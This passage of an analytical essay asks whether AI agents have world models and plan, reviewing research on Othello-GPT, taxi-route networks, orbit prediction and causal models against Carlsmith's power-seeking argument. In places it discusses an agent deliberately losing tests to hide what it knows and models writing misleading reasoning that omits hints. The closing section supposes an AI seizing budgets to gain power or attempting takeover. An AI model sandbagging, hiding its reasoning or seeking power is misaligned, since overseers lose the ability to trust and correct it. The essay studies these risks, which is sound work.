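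But this machine is good only at the bets, whereas the theorem is about agents that are good at every goal up to a certain depth. According to Cifuentes, the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and even with two states, two actions and a depth of 3 there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No physical table could hold a separate entry for each goal, so an agent of realistic size that did well at all of them would have to reuse the same knowledge for different purposes, which is much more like having a model than a table. This is a good reason to think that a truly general agent uses what it contains, although it isn't part of the proof.

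An agent that could pursue any deep goal nearly as well as possible would qualify as a planner by Carlsmith's "close enough" standard because of its behaviour, at least in the environment where it had that ability. If we gave it a goal that it could achieve only by first getting control of the charging station, we should expect it to do so. By the theorem, the predictions implied by its behaviour would also be roughly correct.

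The theorem does not cover the events that matter most to Carlsmith's argument. It applies only to environments where every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent changes such as humanity's loss of power. A failed attempt to disempower humanity might also get an AI system switched off permanently, and nobody can bet on how 25 attempts would turn out if the first one ends the series. The theorem also requires a finite list of states, which is easy to write for a small maze but not for a government.

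Richens and colleagues hope that people will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Usefully, the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. They also describe a version of the method for an agent that may be mistaken about its environment. If the agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs, the same bets reveal those beliefs, true or false. We could then find out, for example, whether a robot believes a certain door leads to the room with its off switch.

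Both versions assume that the agent is trying to win its bets. An agent that recognised the test and had reason to hide what it knew could lose some of them on purpose. It would then violate the regret bound, so the theorem would not apply to it. An honest agent that knows its environment well but plans badly can also violate the bound, so poor results on the bets wouldn't show that an agent has no world model.

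## Do language models have a usable model of the world in their weights?

Researchers can't use bets to find out everything a language model knows about the real world, because nobody can list all the world's states. They have therefore trained small language models on worlds simple enough to describe completely. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. If researchers replace the text with records of board games or taxi rides, they can compare what the network has learned with the real board or streets.

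### Reading a board off a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or E3, with no information that there was a board or that discs change colour. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

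Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers changed the network's activations until the probe detected, for example, a black disc in place of a white one, then let the network finish its prediction. The predicted moves contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, measured against the legal moves on the altered board. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so memorized games can't explain that result.

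Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Using these labels, a probe that only weights and adds up activations was right about more than 99% of squares. The researchers could also flip or erase a disc in the model's record of the board by adding a single pattern of numbers to the activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

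A board position describes only the present state of the game. To update it after each move, Othello-GPT also needs something like a transition function, and Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents which discs the latest move has flipped. Othello-GPT therefore arguably has a world model. It isn't a planner, because it learned to predict random legal moves, which gives it no basis for preferring one legal move to another.

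### The rival explanation

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Few squares are empty late in a game, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses both the board and simpler rules.

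Othello-GPT may consist entirely of shortcuts. One might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 held an opposing disc and C4 a friendly one, then B4 has flipped. Thousands of such rules, each covering a small part of the board, could produce nearly perfect play without any general procedure for flipping discs. Researchers who analyzed the network's internals in 2024 thought this best described how it works out the board, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more compact method.

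We can't tell the two explanations apart by counting legal moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

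They propose two harder tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the network should allow that continuation only there. A set of local rules is likely to fail the first test, because different histories trigger different rules.

### The taxi that knew Manhattan

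Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was recorded as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, then north-east. One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced for new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from random wandering between places. Nearly every turn that either network predicted was legal.

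The researchers then introduced detours, by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. There was always still a way to reach the destination. This is the share of rides on which the network nevertheless gave a valid route:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
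| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the same-state test, and even the random-route network scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could have ruined an otherwise good map, they added mistakes to directions from the true map at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real streets.

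Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route network and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the activation pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network produced the move that would finish the ride from the new position. Inserting patterns for random intersections produced that move only 8% of the time.

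The network had a transition function for Manhattan. When the researchers inserted its pattern for an intersection and then gave it a move, for 77% of streets the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. The network also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that information, it still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

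The network got lost because its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of its activations. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This situation almost never occurred in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, success on rides with detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This change would not have helped if the network had no map, but 28% of the detour rides still failed.

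The shortest-route network did lack a good map, even though it gave almost perfect directions. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections reliably from its activations, and could recover only 24% of the streets, compared with 89% of the streets from the random-route network. A much larger network trained on slightly varied shortest routes did no better on the streets, so size wasn't the problem. These results fit the calculation in the previous section, where excellent performance on one goal revealed very little about an environment.

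Both sides of the original dispute were therefore partly right. A network's behaviour, good or bad, doesn't prove whether it has a map. The heuristics explanation also matters less for Carlsmith's argument than it might seem to. Under his "close enough" standard, enough local rules that agree with each other would count as a model wherever they hold. The important question is where they stop holding. On the long rides, even a good map was little help once the network had lost track of its position.

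### Kepler or Newton?

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this force law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

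To see how the network generalised to something new, they gave it some true values for the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should have found this easy. Instead, its predictions followed a different strange formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

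The same paper found a likely shortcut in networks trained on Othello. When the researchers trained them further to report the whole board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks had kept enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training had rewarded.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With up to 100 past positions as input, this network learned Kepler's method. Probes could read the size and shape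 of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the forces less well. With only the last two positions as input, it represented the forces almost perfectly.

The network with the longer memory made better predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough for a world model, and they suspect that a network that has only fitted curves will fail in situations unlike its training data. A planner would also have a more practical problem, because an ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's past path doesn't predict where an engine burn would send it.

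### What changes with a real language model

Unlike a network trained only on orbits, large language models are trained on many physics books and on text full of actions followed by their consequences. Zhu points out that predicting the next token can therefore teach a model several things. Given a description of someone leaving milk on a high flame, the model has to predict what happens next. Given a burnt pan, it may have to predict what someone did. Given a hungry person in a kitchen, it has to predict an action, which is closer to learning a policy.

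Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law, so the most likely explanation is that they didn't connect it with the numbers they were given, which a physics student might also have failed to do.

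Experts still disagree about how to interpret such failures. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that models which write one token after another lack world models in principle. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues accept that language models represent some facts about objects and space, but say that next-token training doesn't force those representations to stay consistent as events unfold. They add that mistakes accumulate over a long text, as they do when a learned model like Dreamer's runs for many steps.

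This last argument leaves out corrections. If each token had a 99.99% chance of keeping the reasoning on track, a run of 100,000 tokens would stay on track about once in 22,000 attempts. But today's agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which can easily require that many tokens. An agent that can run its code sees error messages and fixes its mistakes, as a programmer does.

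Alaswad and colleagues also tested leading language models on a game they had invented, called FLUX, after describing its rules in ordinary language. The models won about 11% of their games, while agents trained by reinforcement learning won about 79%, using a simulator that the researchers had built from the same rules. The language models made illegal moves, lost track of the state of the game and failed to look far enough ahead.

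The comparison is hardly fair, since the trained agents had practised and always had the exact state of the game. But the language models' failure is still informative, because they lost track of the state, as the taxi network did despite having a good map. *WMLLM* (2026) summarises other recent tests and similarly finds that language models can predict well over short stretches but are less reliable over long ones without extra structure or training. The FLUX result dates from May 2026, and newer models may well do better.

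### Does the model choose its words with an end in view?

None of this shows that a language model uses the information in its weights to choose what to do, and until recently nobody could check whether it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, produced particular answers.

One of their cases was a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green",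 which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

The last edit is the most convincing because the words leading up to "green" changed to fit the new ending. If the edit had affected only the final word, the rest of the line would have stayed the same. This is planning in Carlsmith's sense on a very small scale, since the model chooses words because they lead to a particular ending. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model compares options. Two candidate rhymes were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show the model working out what would follow from each. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

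In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One test relied on the model having to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In the models that planned, activity representing a later word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an". Larger models did this better. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom prepared for it far in advance. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the improvement with size is probably more informative than the limits of what they could do.

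Planning a rhyme still requires much less than planning to change something in the world, because the model only has to predict how a sentence will read six or seven words later.

### Plans written out in words

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained many of their models to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A model can now list several approaches, predict what is wrong with each, and choose one. The text also serves as memory. DRC, the Sokoban network, planned better when it had extra thinking steps, and reasoning text gives a language model thousands of them.

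An agent's written reasoning can include sentences about what would happen if it changed a certain file. These sentences would settle the question if we could take them at face value, but they may be like the business plan that Carlsmith refused to count.

Lindsey and colleagues observed Claude 3.5 Haiku writing misleading reasoning. They gave it a problem that included the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute, and mentioned an answer the user had supposedly reached. The model wrote out steps that ended at the user's answer. The researchers could see inside the network that the model had started from that answer and worked backwards to find a cosine value that would produce it.

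People usually cite this, correctly, as evidence that we can't trust reasoning text, but it is also evidence of planning. The model started from a given end, computed which intermediate step would lead there, and wrote that step without revealing that it had worked backwards. Working backwards is one of the planning methods that Carlsmith's definition explicitly covers.

In a larger experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and measured how often models left them out of their written reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The absence of a plan from a model's text is therefore poor evidence that the model has no plan. However, a model can easily use a hint without writing anything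 down. A task with dozens of interdependent steps is much harder to do that way, so the model is more likely to rely partly on what it writes.

We can test whether a written plan guides an agent's actions by editing the plan, much as researchers edited a model's internal representation of an Othello board. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will copy a database before changing its format. We could alter the note to say that the copy already exists, and see whether the agent skips that step and adjusts the later ones. If it does, the written plan guides its actions. If it makes the copy anyway without checking whether one exists, it may be following a habit rather than the plan. Editing the note is easier than editing activations because we don't first have to find out how the network stores its plan.

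### Judging today's agents by Carlsmith's rule

Carlsmith counts only the knowledge that a system uses in planning, so a language model's weights don't meet the world-model requirement by themselves, but an agent built on them may well meet it.

An agent that has to change how a large program stores dates must work out which other parts of the program rely on the old format, choose an order that doesn't break everything at once, make the changes, run the tests and revise its approach when some of them fail. The program may be new to the model, and habits learned from the code and tasks in its training don't contain this program's odd connections between files. The agent therefore has to combine general knowledge of programming with what it has just read to predict what the change will do to this program.

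Upreti and colleagues suggest a simple behavioural test in which an engineer injects different kinds of error into the results of an agent's tools. An agent that repeats the same call after every error behaves like a model-free system, while one that identifies the type of error and changes its strategy behaves like a model-based one. The researchers haven't yet run the test, and it seems a little too easy to pass, because an agent could learn from practice to respond to each common error message with a standard remedy, without predicting anything.

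The revaluation test from the experiments on rats would be harder to pass by habit, and it is much easier to give to a language model than to DRC because we can change the situation just by describing the change. For example, a note in the project's instructions could say that running the usual test command will now erase the customer records. The agent has probably run such commands thousands of times in training, nearly always with good results. An agent acting from habit would run the command again, while a planner would combine the note with what it knows about the command and look for another way to test its work, even though it has never seen the command do any harm. We could make the test harder by splitting the information between two files so that the agent has to infer the danger from both.

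I expect good agents to pass most tests of this kind, since it is hard to see how they could otherwise finish a day's work on unfamiliar code. If they do, they are agentic planners in software by Carlsmith's standard, and the question of whether "language models" have world models is too broad to be useful, because the same weights may support planning in one setting and not in another. For example, a model may plan for hours when asked to repair a program, but it needs no plan to answer a question about a random fact.

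The rule also has to be applied to each subject separately. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and colleagues showing that language models can represent something described in their prompt but sometimes fail to use that representation. An agent could likewise plan with an accurate model of a program's files without using the knowledge in its weights about the people who will read its work. One sentence in the instructions may be enough to make that knowledge relevant to the plan.

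## Is predicting enough, or must the model be causal?

Language models get most of their knowledge of people from text, and much of that text describes what somebody did and what happened next. A planner needs to know what would happen if it did the same thing. The outcomes can differ. If the system at the fork had only watched strong walkers take the left-hand path, any success they had might be due to their strength rather than the path.

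An *observational prediction*, P(outcome | action), describes what tends to happen in cases where somebody takes an action. An *interventional prediction*, P(outcome | do(action)), describes what would happen if the planner took the action, regardless of what usually leads people to take it.

### A drug that looks harmful

Take 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them mild cases and half severe. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 50% in severe ones, so both groups do better with it. Doctors saved it mainly for the sickest, and gave it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones:

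| | Got the drug | Recovered | Didn't get it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| Severe | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

Now suppose the hospital's database lists treatments and recoveries but leaves out severity. A planner that learns from it will predict a 54% chance of recovery with the drug and 75% without, so it will withhold the drug. But the drug works: 70% of patients would recover if all of them received it, compared with 55% if none did.

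The two predictions for the drug come from slightly different sums:

- P(recovery | drug) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54
- P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Both sums use the same recovery rates, 90% for mild cases and 50% for severe ones. The first weights these rates by the shares of mild and severe cases among patients who got the drug. The second uses the shares among all patients, because giving everyone the drug doesn't change how ill they were beforehand.

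Severity is a *confounder*, meaning that it influences both the choice of action and the outcome. A database of a million such patients would give the same misleading percentages. Even acting on the prediction might not expose the mistake. If the planner withheld the drug from the next thousand patients, 55% of them would recover. This is far below the predicted 75% but still just above the 54% on file for the drug, so the planner could continue to withhold it.

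### When the two predictions agree

Once the database includes severity, the planner's predictions match what the drug would actually do. For a mild case it predicts 90% with the drug and 80% without it, and for a severe case 50% and 30%, so it gives the drug to both. These predictions are correct because, within each group, the patients who got the drug were no sicker than the ones who didn't.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states the general condition. If *h* is everything the planner knows about a situation, then P(outcome | *h*, action) equals P(outcome | *h*, do(action)) provided that

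- among cases with the same *h*, the choice of action had nothing to do with how the patient, or whatever else is at stake, would have fared under each action,
- somebody sometimes took the action in cases like *h*, and
- the action in the records is the same one the planner would take.

The second condition would fail if doctors had given the drug to every severe case, because the records would include no severe cases without the drug. The third would fail if "drug" in the database covered several doses.

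Systems that learn by playing usually avoid confounding. MuZero and the Sokoban network DRC chose their own actions in training based on the visible board, so the training records weren't missing any information that influenced a move.

Deciding what to hold fixed takes some causal knowledge. Suppose the doctors had instead tossed a coin for each patient, and the hospital had recorded severity a week after treatment. The table could contain exactly the same numbers, but the drug would be turning mild cases into severe ones. The correct predictions would then be 54% with the drug and 75% without, and comparing patients of equal severity would hide the harm. In this example, the dates would be enough to tell the two cases apart, but they can't be worked out from the percentages.

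### Taking one's own choice as evidence

A system that learns from recordings of someone else is more likely to go wrong if it relies on prediction alone. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings leave out what the expert knew, so a model trained on them correctly learns that whoever opens a box in the recordings finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is 50%.

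Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, as if someone who knew the answer had chosen it. As in the hospital example, the correction is to weight each possibility by how likely it was before the action, which gives P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

They also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the recordings knows which is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model knows these figures but not which machine is best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That loss is three times as likely if machine 1 is best as if machine 3 is. But the deluded model also treats its own choice as evidence, and the expert would have chosen machine 3 six times as often if it were best. The odds in favour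 of machine 3 therefore double after a loss.

In one run, the deluded model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another run it kept playing mostly machine 2, and in a third it happened to settle on machine 1. When the model learned only from the payouts and not from its own choices, it was playing machine 1 almost every time by the end of all three runs.

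Language models are open to the same mistake because the words they write go back into their input alongside the user's. If a model guesses a diagnosis in its first sentence, it may continue as if that sentence came from a doctor who had examined the patient. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the input contains enough information about the hidden facts. Something similar could happen to Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from recordings of human players but has a memory of only 9.6 seconds. If players often dig towards caves they saw a minute earlier, the model may learn that digging tends to reveal caves.

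Their remedy requires an expert to be available during training. As the system acts, the expert shows what they would have done at each point it reaches. A fixed set of recordings can't supply this, because once the system does something the expert didn't, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn from recordings alone when the recordings omit what the expert knew.

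Predicting a good outcome first doesn't solve the problem. Some robot controllers predict a video of what will happen next and then work out which movement goes with it. A system that treated patients this way would predict recovery for 64.5% of them, the share who recovered in the records. It would then give the drug to 42% of the patients it predicted would recover and 65% of the rest, also matching the records. Overall, half the patients would get the drug, the same share as under the doctors. Yu proves that any perfectly trained system of this kind just reproduces the behaviour in its data. If engineers set the prediction to recovery for every patient and had the system choose treatments to match, it would do worse. It would give the drug to only 42% of patients, because most of those who recovered in the records were mild cases who never had it.

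Such a system predicts the future but isn't a planner by Carlsmith's definition, because it never asks which action would bring about more recoveries.

### Learning to experiment by reading

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that systems that only fit observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, accept this limit for purely observational data, but point out that a system can learn passively from a record of someone else's experiments.

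In one study, an agent was trained only to imitate an expert. In each episode, five variables called A to E influenced one another in a new random pattern. The expert spent the first five steps setting each variable in turn and watching what changed, then used the results to push one of them as high as possible. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The agent was then tested on episodes in which D was the strongest influence on E, and was allowed to do its own experiments. It got close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched an ideal planner's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had worked best. Watching without experimenting wasn't enough.

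This agent had learned how to discover causal relationships, including ones it had never encountered. The result is consistent with the boxes example, where the expert knew something that never appeared in the recordings. In this experiment, the expert started out knowing no more than the agent, and the recordings showed the expert learning, so the agent could see everything that the expert's later choices depended on.

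Text contains a great deal of interventional data. A scientific paper describes interventions and their results, and Lampinen and colleagues note that these data are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Text also includes people's reasons for what they did. If a doctor writes that a patient got the drug because the case was severe, the notes include the confounder, which is severity.

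The researchers tested the value of explanations with scenes in which the right object stood out by its colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others learned to predict explanations that mentioned texture. In a later test, where a different object stood out by each feature, the first group chose by shape and the second by texture.

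In one test, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture mattered in each round of a game. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could solve new rounds in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

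These experiments involved a handful of variables and tests that could be run freely, so they were far simpler than finding out how a government would respond to an action. Lampinen and colleagues also expect systems that train on the results of their own actions to develop more robust strategies, and AI companies now train most leading language models partly in that way.

Sometimes very little experimenting is enough. Yu describes a family of choices between two actions in which no amount of recorded behaviour can guarantee a good decision, but one informative trial can. In the hospital, a planner could toss a coin to choose each new patient's treatment. After a few hundred patients, it would see recovery rates of about 70% and 55% for the two treatments, even if it had no information about severity.

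### Coping with a changed world

A planner that has run this trial knows how the drug affects the hospital's current mix of patients. If an epidemic changes that mix, or another treatment starts to interact with the drug, the trial's results may no longer hold. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of which things in its environment influence which others, and how strongly.

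An assistant that decides each night whether to pack an umbrella could use a barometer to predict rain, because low air pressure both brings rain and lowers the barometer's needle. On ordinary days, the assistant only needs to know that a low needle goes with rain. But if it learns that a child has jammed the needle at "stormy", it should ignore the reading. If it learns instead that something has really lowered the pressure, it should pack the umbrella. To get both cases right, it has to know that low pressure is a cause of rain and that a low needle is only a sign of it.

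The proof uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the assistant packs whenever rain is more likely than not. We tell it that with probability *p* somebody will force the pressure down, and that otherwise somebody will keep the day dry. If low pressure brings rain 80% of the time, the chance of rain is 0.8*p*, so a perfect assistant starts to pack at *p* = 0.625. We can then recover the 80% from the switching point by calculating 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If we instead say that somebody will move the needle, the assistant makes the same decisions whether the needle is moved up or down, so we can infer that the needle doesn't cause rain.

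Answers to enough questions like these determine the whole network of causes behind whatever the agent cares about, including causes it can't observe. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains intuitively that to control an outcome under any disturbance, an agent must know how the outcome's immediate causes work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered network has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such disturbances.

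The theorem has some strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to it. Packing an umbrella doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision depends on the environment. An assistant that could always pack at no cost would need to know nothing about rain.
- Somebody tells the agent what has changed.
- The agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of those changes.

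The first assumption rules out chess, Sokoban and anything that could count as seeking power. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). They also apply it to agents that act over many steps and observe only part of their environment.

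The third assumption makes the result more widely applicable. Coping with a change is easier for an agent that knows what the change is, so an agent that has to find out for itself needs at least the same knowledge. The last assumption is the hard one to meet, since no real agent copes with every possible change to its world. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete network.

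Success at new goals requires less knowledge than this. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that is good at many goals in one fixed environment must have learned the environment's transition function. That function gives the chance that tomorrow will bring both rain and a low needle, and an agent can use it to pursue any goal involving either. But Richens and colleagues point out that when two things change in the same time step, almost any transition function is compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can therefore be perfect at every goal without knowing which causes which, as long as nobody interferes with either of them.

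A transition function does contain some causal knowledge, however, because it includes the effects of the agent's own actions. If the assistant could push the needle, its transition function would show that pushing it doesn't bring rain. The function can leave out the effects of changes that none of the agent's actions could make.

### Does it help to build causal structure in?

Engineers could give a planner's model an explicit causal structure instead of relying on it to learn one. In October 2026, *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in seven artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables, each influenced by some of the others. An action sets a variable to a chosen value. The planner considers six actions, simulates each for three steps, and rejects any that it predicts will push a "safety" variable past a limit. If none are left, it does nothing.

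The causal model had a small network for each variable and learned which other variables fed into it. Its three rivals each used a single network for everything, and one of them resembled Dreamer. The scores below measure safety violations, with 0 for a planner that knows the true rules and 1 for a planner that assumes its actions change nothing:

| World and type of action | Causal model | Best rival |
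|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, sets two at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, sets two at once | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The other models in this table had help, because Madapathi had programmed the planner to apply each action correctly to the variables it sets. The causal model still predicted three steps ahead more accurately than the others in all 396 comparisons. It also found exactly the right network of influences in every run with 10 variables. The difference in the first row is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The second row is more convincing. No model had been trained on two variables set at once, and the causal model could combine what it had learned about each separately.

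Several other changes made little difference or worsened the results. Building in the rule that an action fixes a variable's value, instead of having the causal model learn it, improved its score only from 0.26 to 0.25. Extra examples of what a different action would have done didn't consistently help the rival models, and helped the standard causal model only in the larger worlds. When the model had to learn its own variables, as Dreamer does, it scored 0.68 and 0.90, worse than any rival. It applied an instruction such as "set variable 3" to its own third variable, which needn't correspond to the real one. Even a model that started with the true network scored 0.24 and 0.34, so most of the remaining errors came from noisy measurements and imperfectly learned influences.

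Madapathi also withdrew a much larger result. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the causal model cut safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But that causal model had learned a network with no links, while the true network had eight. Madapathi had mistaken these eight errors for a nearly correct answer. The test was also flawed, because a model could pass it just by knowing that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, and because the dangerous values lay outside the range the models had trained on. With values inside that range, the Transformer's violations fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

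In these worlds, random choices determined which variables changed during training, so the causal model had no confounding to overcome. The experiments, which included no language models, therefore test whether causal structure helps with new combinations of actions. The results suggest that it does, at least in worlds built from the same kind of parts as the model.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) deals with confounding directly. It runs a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once without it, and trains a world model to predict the difference. The model's error about the effects of actions was 28.4% lower than that of a model trained on the same runs as separate examples. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. The method requires returning to the same starting state, which is impossible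 in a hospital ward but often possible for a coding agent that can restore a backup.

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) study language-model agents that coordinate several services, such as payment and delivery. An agent may have seen shipments follow many payment updates because a hidden event, perhaps a call from the customer, led staff to do both. If the agent then updates the payment itself, the order may not ship. Song and Cai prove that in such cases, a model fitted to past sequences will keep making errors of at least a certain size when the agent acts, however much data the model has. In their tests, adding causal structure helped most when an agent's tools depended directly on one another.

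### How much the definition demands

Carlsmith's wording requires a model of how actions lead to outcomes, so the system must predict P(outcome | do(action)) for each action it compares. It doesn't need a full causal network or predictions about changes that only other people could make. An accurate transition function is enough, so MuZero doesn't need any further causal model to qualify.

The predictions don't have to be right. The planner that learned from the incomplete database believes that 54% of patients will recover if it gives the drug and 75% if it withholds it, so it withholds the drug. Its causal model is false, but it still has one. It is a planner by the "close enough" standard, because we can predict that it will withhold the drug if we assume that it wants patients to recover and believes the drug harms them. So confounding rarely stops a system from being an agentic planner,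 although it can make its plans very bad.

Strategic awareness requires fairly accurate predictions about power, and a system that learns from records of human behaviour can get them wrong. For example, people who control large budgets may seldom be overruled, partly because organisations give large budgets to people they already trust. A system that learned only this correlation might expect seizing a budget to protect it from interference, when it would actually trigger an audit.

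That mistake could lead a system to seek power without good reason, and probably to fail. It would be unwise to rely on such mistakes lasting, because an agent learns from every command it runs and every request it sends, and the text it trained on is full of other people's attempts to gain power, often with an explanation of why they worked or didn't. The agent still can't rehearse a takeover, so it would have to predict the result by combining what it knows about the separate steps. Madapathi's causal model did this better than competing models when setting two variables at once, but it tracked at most 20 variables, none of which represented people.

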